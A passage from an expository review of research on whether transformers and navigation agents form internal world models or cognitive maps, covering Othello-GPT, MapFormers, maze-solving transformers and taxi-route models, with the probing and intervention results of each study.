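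As the record grew longer, the transformer's internal activity came to reflect the layout of the grid. It reflected the layout almost as well when the researchers removed the reward from the record, and learning a layout without reward is a form of latent learning.

Fang and Rajan then asked whether the transformer was model-free or model-based. A model-free learner should represent how valuable each location is. In the grids, linear probes could read a value from the network, but it matched the straight-line distance to the reward better than the number of steps to it. In the other environments, which were mazes that forked repeatedly, the probes could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide an agent through the whole maze.

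A model-based learner that searches for a route when it has to move should consult its records of the places along the way. The transformer instead relied mainly on records of places near its current location and near the goal. It still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to records of the places in between. They concluded that its procedure was neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense, and inferred what it probably does instead.

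In the grids, the transformer seems to combine neighboring steps from the record into a layout, estimate where it and the goal are, and move in the direction of the goal. Linear probes could read both its position and the angle to the goal by the second of its three layers. Blocking access at that layer to records near its current square or the goal disrupted its choices.

In the forking mazes, direction doesn't help. The test maze had 127 locations, and the right move was to go deeper into a left or right branch at only 6 of them. Everywhere else, the transformer could head back toward the entrance. It seems to mark the records on the path between the entrance and the reward. To choose a move, it checks whether its current location appears in a marked record, and heads back if it doesn't.

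"Neither" fairly describes how the transformer chooses a move, but not what it does beforehand. As it processes the record, the transformer links recorded steps to mark the path, much as a program that plans backward from a goal does, and stores the results for later. The successor representation also computes its predictions in advance. In both kinds of environment, the transformer chose its moves using knowledge of how places were arranged or connected, so it had a cognitive map even though it did not search the map when choosing.

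### Objects an agent passed but was never sent to

Fang and Rajan supplied the right record for each environment, and Wijmans and colleagues gave the second agent a memory of the house it was in. An agent that has spent a long time in a maze may have no such record. Its knowledge of the maze is in its connections, and it has to use that knowledge for goals it didn't have while it was learning. Rats can do this. If they walk past food when they aren't hungry, they can go straight to it later when they are.

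In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested whether artificial agents can do the same. Each maze contained 20 objects spread across a grid of small rooms, and the agent could see only a few squares around it. In training, the researchers sent it to 15 of the objects. It often passed the other 5 but never had to go to them. Each maze had a different set of 5, so the agent practiced seeking every type of object in at least one maze.

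The agents learned to reach the 15 trained objects from new starting points, so they would count as place learners in a plus maze. But they did poorly at reaching the 5 objects they hadn't been trained to reach. They found some of these, but they could do that by wandering, without any knowledge of the maze. Agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents trained to imitate the best routes had similar results.

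The training procedure also required the agents to reconstruct or predict what they saw, so the network had to process even objects that were irrelevant to the current goal. But it didn't store them in a way that helped the agents find them later.

Lampinen and colleagues think this is a general weakness of storing knowledge in connections. Training strengthens whatever helps with the current task, and what it stores may be useless for a different one. They found a similar failure in transformers trained on simple statements about invented things. The models learned thousands of relations in both directions, but when a particular relation had appeared in only one direction, they almost never got the reverse right. They got it right easily when the original statement was in the prompt.

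The researchers therefore gave the maze agents access to past episodes, using software that always picked out the relevant ones and added them to the agent's memory. The agents then reached the neglected objects significantly more often, though still much less often than the objects they had been trained to reach.

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the benefit of access to old episodes depended on training episodes in which they had to visit several goals in the same maze. Such episodes reward an agent for remembering something it passed on the way to an earlier goal. Agents that had only one goal per episode failed to use the retrieved memories for neglected objects. Agents trained in 100 mazes instead of 3,072 also did badly. Agents apparently learn to use their memory flexibly only if their training requires it.

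The perfect retrieval software also picked out the past episodes that contained the object an agent needed. A real agent would have to find them itself among thousands of episodes, which is a hard part of the problem. For agents that learned by imitation, the researchers even had to select episodes that started near the agent's current location.

Some machine-learning researchers use "latent learning" in a different sense. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models improved at mathematics and at operating computer interfaces during a training phase without rewards. Once rewards began, they improved more than models that had been rewarded throughout. The training follows the schedule of Tolman and Honzik's experiment, but the study doesn't test whether a model can use what it learned about its surroundings to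 reach a new goal.

### Building path integration into a transformer

Fang and Rajan's transformer had to learn how to organize its records by place. A standard transformer marks each item in a sequence by its order of arrival, so two visits to the same spot get different marks. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) changes the marks so that they can represent locations instead.

A common way to mark order is to rotate part of an item's internal code by a fixed angle for every step in the sequence. In a MapFormer, the network learns how far each item should turn the code. If θₜ is the rotation for item t, the mark after t items depends on the sum

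θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₜ

A move up can then add a rotation, a move down can subtract the same amount, and an observation can add nothing. After the moves up, right, right and down, the up and down rotations cancel, leaving the same mark as two moves right. The network does this path integration with several rotations that turn at different speeds, rather like grid-cell modules with different spacings. A computer can calculate all the sums in parallel, which is much faster than updating the position one step at a time.

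Rambaud and colleagues trained the models on walks across a grid, each written as a list of alternating moves and observations. The models had to predict the next observation, and the list did not mark which items were moves. Objects were placed at random, so a model could reliably predict the next observation only when the walk returned to an earlier location. The table shows how often the models predicted correctly on these return visits.

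| Model | Walks like those in training | Walks twice as long on a larger, emptier grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, one layer | 46% | 39% |
| Standard transformer, four layers | 82% | 68% |
| MapFormer limited to one dimension of movement | 66% | 62% |
| MapFormer with two dimensions | 100% | 99% |

The one-layer MapFormer in the bottom row learned opposite rotations for opposite moves and almost no rotation for observations, as the theory predicts. It did badly on a two-dimensional grid when the researchers limited it to one dimension of movement, which is good evidence that it used the rotations to track location.

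Unlike Banino and colleagues, Rambaud and colleagues gave their network no position targets, but they did build in a strong tendency to add up movements. Their experiment therefore shows that this design makes a map easier to learn, though it gives little evidence about whether an ordinary network would learn one. The parallel method works only where the order of moves doesn't matter, as on an open grid. In a family tree, for example, a parent's sibling is not the same person as a sibling's parent, so the network has to process such relations in sequence.

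In addition, the MapFormer's task was to predict what it would observe along a route chosen for it, not to navigate. Rambaud and colleagues have not yet tested whether an agent with this design would use its map to reach a goal.

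## Do transformers trained on moves represent the board or the maze?

Unlike a MapFormer, Othello-GPT has no built-in mechanism for adding up movements. It is an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained only to continue written records of Othello games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to find out whether such a network only memorizes which moves tend to follow which, or also represents the board.

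In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, so remembering who played on a square is not enough to work out who owns it.

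Othello-GPT's input is a list of moves, written with an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 squares that start empty. It never receives a picture of the board or the rules, and the symbols don't indicate which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict each next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

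To find out whether the network had memorized whole games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal on test games it had not seen. Othello-GPT therefore does not replay stored games, as the Brute did on Atari. It could still have learned a large set of associations between recent moves and the next one, without representing the board.

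### Reading the board from the network's activity

Li and colleagues trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activity after a given layer. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT does represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

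Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), to the opponent ("yours") or to nobody. With these labels, accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 99%.

These labels suit the game because the rules are the same for both colors. Whichever color is playing, a legal move traps some of "yours" between two of "mine". A network that uses these labels therefore needs only one set of rules. If it used black and white instead, it would need two sets and would have to track whose turn it was.

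A linear probe can only add up the network's activity with fixed weights, so it failed with the old black and white labels. A square is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Being "mine" counts toward black on one turn and against it on the next, and no fixed weight can do both. A nonlinear probe succeeded because it can combine ownership with whose turn it is. A linear probe can therefore fail either because the information is missing or because the labels don't match how the network represents it.

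### Editing one square

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the board to predict moves, so both teams also ran interventions. A simple position shows what an edit should do. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at D6, trapping the disc on D5 and turning it black. White now has only the disc on E4 and can choose from three legal moves, each of which traps one black disc.

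Since White is about to move, the network should represent D5 as "yours". A researcher can change this by adding a vector to the network's activity at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activity, v is the direction that the linear probe associates with "D5 is mine", and α sets the strength of the edit. If the network uses its representation of the board, its predictions should change as follows.

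| Owner of D5 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black (the real board) | C4, C6, E6 |
| White (the edited board) | C4, D3, D7, E6, F5 |

White can no longer play C6, because D5 is not a black disc to trap. But with D5 white, White can now trap D4 by playing D3, D6 by playing D7, and E5 by playing F5. The input moves have not changed, so a network that predicted directly from them would still predict C6 and not the three new moves. After the first move, Black always has four discs and White one, so no legal game leads to the edited board, and the network can't have learned from experience how to continue from it.

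Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. For each edit, they adjusted the network's activity in small steps until their nonlinear probe decoded the new board. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the new board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. Nanda and colleagues did about as well with a faster method, adding a single vector at each layer. Changing a disc's owner reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

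The edits made the network produce the right moves for a different board, which is strong evidence that it uses its representation of the board. Replacing the stored goal similarly redirected Banino and colleagues' agent.

Several different networks learn to represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. They report that the models learned very similar board features, and that these features could be linked to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labeled examples.

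### How much of the board can a probe get for free?

The list of moves determines the board. In principle, a powerful enough probe could therefore calculate the board from any network that stored the moves, even if the network never represented the board. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because they can do so little calculation. But even a simple method can predict much of the board, because occupied squares never become empty again and many discs still belong to the player who placed them.

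Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such guesses go. Garg trained classifiers on a summary that recorded which squares the players had used, who had played on each and how long ago, but never simulated a flip. Their accuracy is the "floor". The "ceiling" is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The share of the gap that a probe closes is

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

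| What the classifier reports | Floor | Linear probe on Othello-GPT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 80% | 74% | None |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 99% | 92% |

A linear probe that gets three quarters of the squares right is less accurate than a record of who played where, which ignores flips. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" is far more accurate than this baseline, so Othello-GPT must represent much of the effect of flips. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white was 89% accurate and closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues' probe had more training data and was 98% accurate, which would close about 90% of the gap.

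The result depends on what the summary leaves out. Garg notes that a summary with rough rules for guessing flips would raise the floor. The test can therefore show that the network takes flips into account, but not whether it calculates them exactly or uses many rough rules.

A high score can also be uninteresting for other reasons, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that deals with these. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) what the network observes of it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns this observation into internal activity. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, such as a linear probe, satisfies

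g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least approximately, where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. In Othello, α(w) is the list of moves and φ(w) is the board.

They add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no similarly simple function could read φ(w) directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if no such function could read φ(w) from the output, since a network trained to report the board would have to represent it. It is "causal" if its contents determine some aspect of what the network does, which researchers can test by changing those contents.

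Othello-GPT's representation of the board as "mine" and "yours" seems to meet all of these conditions. Garg's floor is a demanding version of the input check. Many different boards allow the same legal moves, so the board can't be inferred from the output alone, and the edits show that the represented board affects the predictions.

The definition deliberately omits the effects of actions, so a network could satisfy it by representing the present state without being able to work out what would follow from a move. Othello-GPT was trained on random moves, so looking ahead would have done little to help it predict them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found representations of future moves in a chess network whose play was not random.

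### Many small rules

A person following a game of Othello from a list of moves would update the board after each one. A transformer can't do this for a whole game. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed about past moves, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board move by move would take as many layers as there are moves. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

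In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post, Lin and colleagues presented evidence that the network instead combines many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one unit in the second layer roughly follows this rule:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.*

A4 is at the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 continue in a line from it. If the last player trapped discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, all three now belong to that player, the opponent of whoever moves next. But the rule is only a guess, because the move may have trapped discs in another direction. In that case, some of these squares may belong to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule applies only to this column, so the network needs other units to handle the same pattern elsewhere.

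Some units in later layers detect patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of the opponent's discs ending in one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns in Othello and found units in three layers that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network is just a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains one compact algorithm.

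Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each unit, they trained a small decision tree to predict its activity from the board state, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. When they replaced the well-explained units with the trees, layer by layer, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those units made its predictions much less accurate.

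They also tested whether the rules were local. For a given square, they silenced the units that respond when one line makes a move there legal. They compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where a different line did. Averaged over the 48 squares outside the center, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its normal value in 34% of positions where the chosen line made the move legal, and in 8% of the others. If the network had a single general check for legality, the two figures should have been about the same.

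In most positions, though, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even without the units thought to support it. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the network has other ways of predicting moves that their method missed. They also mention separate work that found circuits that track flips across the whole board and don't work by such rules.

### Does a board built from local rules count as a map?

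Othello-GPT's board representation should count as a cognitive map even though local rules help to build it, because the definition of a cognitive map doesn't depend on how an agent works out the arrangement that the map represents. Most of the network's local rules help to build the board representation or get legal moves from it, so they explain how the network maintains and uses the board. A comment on Lin and colleagues' post suggests that these rules may also be close to the best that this kind of network can do.

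Rules that predicted the next move from past moves without using the board would be closer to response learning. Nanda and colleagues found hints of such rules. From around the middle of the game, the network increasingly produced the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it first represented the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, every empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using it.

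Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish tracking the state of the world from finding a compact principle that connects many facts. They argue that language models can do both while also relying on cruder shortcuts. Othello-GPT seems to track the board state quite well without having one compact rule for flipping discs.

The difference matters most out of distribution. A general procedure for flipping discs would work in any position, but a collection of local rules may fail on patterns that were rare in training. The successful edits to unreachable boards don't rule out this kind of failure. They change the board directly, so they test how the network gets from the board to legal moves but bypass the rules that get it from past moves to the board. A better test of those rules is to check whether the network makes the same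 predictions after different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Researchers have tried this on both Othello and street maps.

### One network, several sets of rules

If Othello-GPT had learned a separate set of responses for every situation, a network trained on two games might be expected to keep them apart. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training networks with the same design on ordinary Othello mixed with one of three variants:

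- **NoMidFlip:** a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, and any between them keep their color.
- **DelFlank:** trapped discs disappear instead of changing color, and a player can move to any square next to one of their own discs.
- **Iago:** the rules are those of ordinary Othello, but the symbols for the squares are scrambled.

Each network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly in both of its games. When the second game was NoMidFlip or DelFlank, linear probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in that game nearly as well as probes trained on the game itself. These networks had apparently learned one way of representing the board and used it for both games.

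Iago tests whether the network's representation of the board depends on the symbols. The directions that represented squares in the two games had an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical, but a single rotation of the whole set raised this to 0.98. The best rotation for random sets gave 0.68. Chawla and colleagues then gave the network a game written in ordinary symbols and rotated its internal activity partway through its layers. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the right moves in Iago's symbols almost perfectly. So the network had learned the same board for both games, in representations that differed only by this rotation.

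Many lists of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. In these cases, the best prediction spreads probability over the legal moves of both games, weighted by how likely each game is. The network still represented most of the board the same way for both games. The representations differed mainly on squares whose contents often differed between the games. From layer 5 onward, the network's activity also indicated which game was more likely.

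Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate to a few components in layers 4 and 5 and edited their activity. Without the edits, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability on moves legal in just one of the two games. Pushing the activity toward ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

The network treated DelFlank differently. A random DelFlank game usually soon includes a move that is illegal in ordinary Othello. Of 20 million such games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to remain legal in both games at move 5, and only about 19 at move 10. A long list of moves that was legal in both therefore probably came from ordinary Othello, and the network's predictions favored that game. Linear probes read the ordinary board from layer 5 with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Editing the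 activity in layer 2 to favor DelFlank raised the accuracy for that board to 77%.

The network thus maintained two versions of the board when training often made both useful, but one degraded when it was rarely needed. This fits the results for blind navigation agents, whose maps also depended on how varied their training was. The experiments covered only pairs of games in equal proportions, in one small network design, so they don't show how a network would handle dozens of conflicting rule sets.

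### A maze written out as text

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves but has no goal to reach. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find routes through mazes. Each maze was a grid of squares, written as a list of connections in random order, followed by a start and a goal. An entry such as "(1,2) ↔ (1,3);" means an agent can pass between those two squares. The network had to continue the text with the squares along the path. The mazes contained no loops, so each had only one correct route.

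Spies and colleagues examined two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, that differed mainly in how they marked the order of the text. Stan learned a separate mark for each position, and Terry used the standard rotations that MapFormers modify. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

In both networks, attention heads in the first layer copied information about the two squares in each connection to the semicolon after it. Later layers could then find the whole connection at that one position.

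The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out how the networks represented the connections. A network can represent more things than it has units by spreading each thing over many units, so a single unit is often hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert the first one's activity into a longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and to reconstruct the activity from that list. Each number, called a feature, often stands for one recognizable thing. The researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they would with a linear probe.

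They then trained decision trees to find which features indicated which connections. In Terry, a single feature was enough for each connection. Stan used one feature for the particular connection and another that was active at semicolons in general. Spies and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed because changing the direction found by a probe would also have disturbed the general semicolon feature.

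Their interventions were like shortcut and detour tests carried out inside the network. To add a connection, they switched on its feature at every semicolon and checked whether the network took the newly opened route. To remove one, they gave the network a maze that included the connection, set its feature to zero, and checked whether the network avoided it. They tried 200 mazes for each connection. In one example, Terry took a different path through a connection that existed only in its edited activity.

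Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. Alternatively, later layers may still have read the removed connections from the original text, which the edit didn't change.

In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, and removing one never worked. The removal tests required mazes with one more connection than usual, and Stan couldn't solve mazes with longer lists of connections than those in its training. But it could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added directly to its internal activity, so its failure on longer lists was at least partly a problem with reading the text rather than with using a larger map.

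These experiments are good evidence that the networks use a representation of the maze to choose a path. Othello-GPT could not show this because it has no goal. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether a network can build a map, because the input lists every connection and the network only has to copy each one into a convenient form. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard, it is doubtful how much of this world model is learned. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to work out the effects of flips that its input does not describe.

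*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) describes a transformer trained on a navigation task in a simulated grid world. It received the starting layout, a written instruction and the actions that carried it out, but never the layouts that those actions produced. Probes could still read these later layouts from its internal activations, and the transformer performed nearly as well as a model trained with all the available information.

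## Does a transformer trained on taxi routes know the street map?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan without giving them a map. The maze transformers had received a complete list of connections before they had to find a route, but these models could only infer the streets from millions of trips.

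The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned Manhattan into a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each running one way. A training example names a starting intersection and a destination, then lists the compass direction of every move, then stops. It never names the intersections in between. Vafa and colleagues made three sets of routes and trained a separate model on each:

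- Shortest paths: the most direct route for each taxi ride (2.9 million routes).
- Noisy shortest paths: the most direct route after lengthening streets at random, as traffic might (31 million routes).
- Random walks: between 3 and 100 random legal moves, with the final intersection listed as the destination (91 million routes).

The models then had to produce routes for pairs of intersections that had not appeared together in training. Between 96% and 99% of their routes followed real streets to the destination. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time. In all three models, the top predicted move was almost always legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity in more than 90% of cases. Othello-GPT had passed similar tests.

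### Naming legal moves is a weak test

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 to explain why such results can mislead. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and any column with space is a legal move. Suppose the columns are 1,000 discs high and a model picks one of the seven at random. Its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The model would score almost perfectly on a test of whether its next move is legal, even though it has no information about the board.

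A tester may have to look many moves ahead to find out whether a model distinguishes two positions. If one board has room for three more discs in a column and another has room for five, both allow the same next move. Their legal moves differ only after three discs have gone into that column, when it is full on the first board but still open on the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that for any two truly different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

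Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In both, a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move a probability of at least 1%.

The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same moves are legal after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one route and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects even one move.

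The distinction test uses pairs of routes that lead to different states, so some continuations are valid after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the correct route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. The random Connect-4 player treats all histories alike, so it would pass every compression test, but its distinction recall would be zero.

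| Training routes | Next move legal | Position read by linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models trained on shortest paths do badly on everything new. The model trained on random walks distinguishes places almost perfectly, but it treats two routes to the same place differently half the time.

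The compression score of 0.50 is less bad than it looks, because the test is very strict. If each of the 30 continuations is 80 moves long, the model has to be consistent on 2,400 moves. A model that was consistent on 99.97% of them, with errors scattered at random, would still fail about half the pairs. Lowering the cutoff from 1% to 0.01% also raises the random-walk model's compression score to 0.79, while its distinction recall stays at 0.97. The shortest-path model does poorly on distinction at every cutoff the researchers tried.

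Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a model made a move that no real street allowed. The random-walk model's map contained streets labeled northwest that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much cleaner. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

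### Forcing the taxi off its route

For a more practical test, Vafa and colleagues added detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's chosen move with a random legal one that still let the taxi reach its destination within 100 moves. These detours could occur at any corner, whereas the rats in Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment met one blocked path. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

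| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path model plans very good routes until a detour forces it off one. It resembles a rat with a strip-map, although such a rat can usually turn around. The random-walk model handles detours well until they replace most of its moves. In a harsher test, each detour forces the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. When these detours replace 75% of its moves, the random-walk model completes 51% of its routes.

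The same tests give different results for two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained, although both nearly always produce legal moves. One learned from synthetic games of random legal moves, and is the network in which researchers found and edited an internal representation of the board. The other learned from championship games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 10% detours | Valid games, 50% detours |
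|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The synthetic network's compression score supports the view that it represents the board. Different orders of moves that lead to the same position lead to nearly the same predictions, so the many local rules that Lin and colleagues found must work together quite reliably. The championship network's score of zero is partly unfair, because strong players avoid bad moves. The network may therefore give a legal but foolish move less than 1% probability, which the test counts as a rejection. But that can't explain why it starts making illegal moves after someone else makes a few odd ones.

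### Inside the random-walk model

All of these tests evaluate a model by its output. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the same taxi models and reached a very different conclusion about the one trained on random walks.

The researchers first averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection its own direction in that activity. At layer 18 of 48, they could identify the taxi's current intersection by finding the closest average. This worked on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections.

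An intervention then tested whether the network uses these directions. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move west of its goal, and intersection T is one move south of the goal. The researchers change the activity h at layer 11 to

h′ = h + 1.5 (u_T − u_X)

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the network uses its represented position, it should now go north, although nothing in its input has changed. In a test with 200 such scenes, the edited network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and edits toward random intersections produced the move only 8% of the time. This is the same kind of evidence as the edited Othello boards.

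The network also represents where streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict which intersection the taxi would reach by moving that way. The probes were right 89% of the time on intersections left out of their training, even for moves the taxi didn't make. The researchers also inserted an intersection's direction into the network's activity, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew the most. Out of more than 4,500 candidates, it was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

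The network seems to keep track of its position by path integration along streets: it updates a recent position with the latest move rather than working through the whole list of moves again at every step. When the researchers erased position information from earlier steps of rides about 30 moves long, they could read the current intersection only 15% of the time, down from 99.8%. Leaving the last six positions intact restored this to 92%. Erasing information about the earlier moves made almost no difference.

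### A compass that points to the goal

To choose among the legal moves at an intersection, the random-walk model uses a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass.

To find it, they sorted moments from training rides into 16 groups according to the bearing of the goal, and averaged the network's activity in each group. If μ_b is the average for group b, measured from the overall average, and θ_b is that group's bearing, then two directions define the compass:

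v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b  and  v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

The activity's components along v_cos and v_sin work like the east-west and north-south parts of an arrow. The arrow's angle gives the goal's bearing, with a median error of 18 degrees on new rides.

When the researchers set the arrow to a chosen bearing and let the model make 12 moves, the taxi's overall direction was typically within 18 degrees of that bearing. When they removed the compass, the taxi still followed the streets, with more than 99% of moves legal, but it reached goals 18 to 32 moves away only 23% of the time, down from 94%. Removing a random part of the model's activity of the same size did no harm.

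Another direction in the network's activity controls how much the taxi wanders. The model learned from random walks, so its routes average 3.7 times the length of the shortest path. Pushing the activity along this direction cut the ratio to 1.26, although the model was not trained to produce direct routes. The taxi still finished at its goal 89% of the time, compared with 95% before.

### How the model loses its place

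The random-walk model fails half the compression tests and draws impossible streets, which is puzzling if its map is so good. Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of these failures to how the model stores intersections.

The network has 1,600 units in each layer and represents more than 4,500 intersections, so it can't give each intersection a direction at right angles to all the others. Instead the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap is considerable. Ninety percent of the variation among intersections lies in only 244 dimensions, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbor's is 48 degrees.

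Overlap between the directions that represent two locations creates interference. Suppose the taxi is at A, and the signal for A has strength 500. If B's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with A's, B also gets a signal of 325. Unrelated activity in the network would have to add over 175 more to B's signal than to A's before the network acted as if the taxi were at B. If the signal for A drops to 240, B gets 156, and a difference of just over 84 is enough.

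Confusing two intersections is often harmless. The network tends to represent intersections with the same legal moves by similar directions, which the researchers call affordance packing. When it confuses two of these, its next move is usually still legal, and its memory of recent positions often lets it recover within a few steps. Confusion causes problems when the signal is so weak that the network mistakes an intersection for one with different exits.

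The signal is weakest late in a ride when the goal is still far away. Random walks rarely produce this situation, since a typical training ride begins only 9 moves from its destination. The pairs of intersections that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps were typically 32 moves apart. Points at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the goal make up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of these test rides, but they account for 57% of the illegal moves. These test rides are out of distribution, which is easy to miss because every street in them also appears in the training data.

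Beckmann and colleagues checked the explanation by editing the network just before it made an error. Clearing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Random edits of the same size reduced it much less.

This explanation also means that a model can fail the compression test without treating one place as two. It may just get lost on the way to a distant destination. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The errors appeared in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

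A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.40 even though fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets. It scored this high because it made the same mistakes after both routes.

### A partial repair

If the map is good and the model is merely losing its place, then telling it where it is should help. After each move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection to the activity at layer 11. For the detour test they used the harsh version, with the least likely legal move forced 75% of the time. (Their own baseline was 63.1%, compared with the 51% that Vafa and colleagues had measured on a smaller sample.)

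| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
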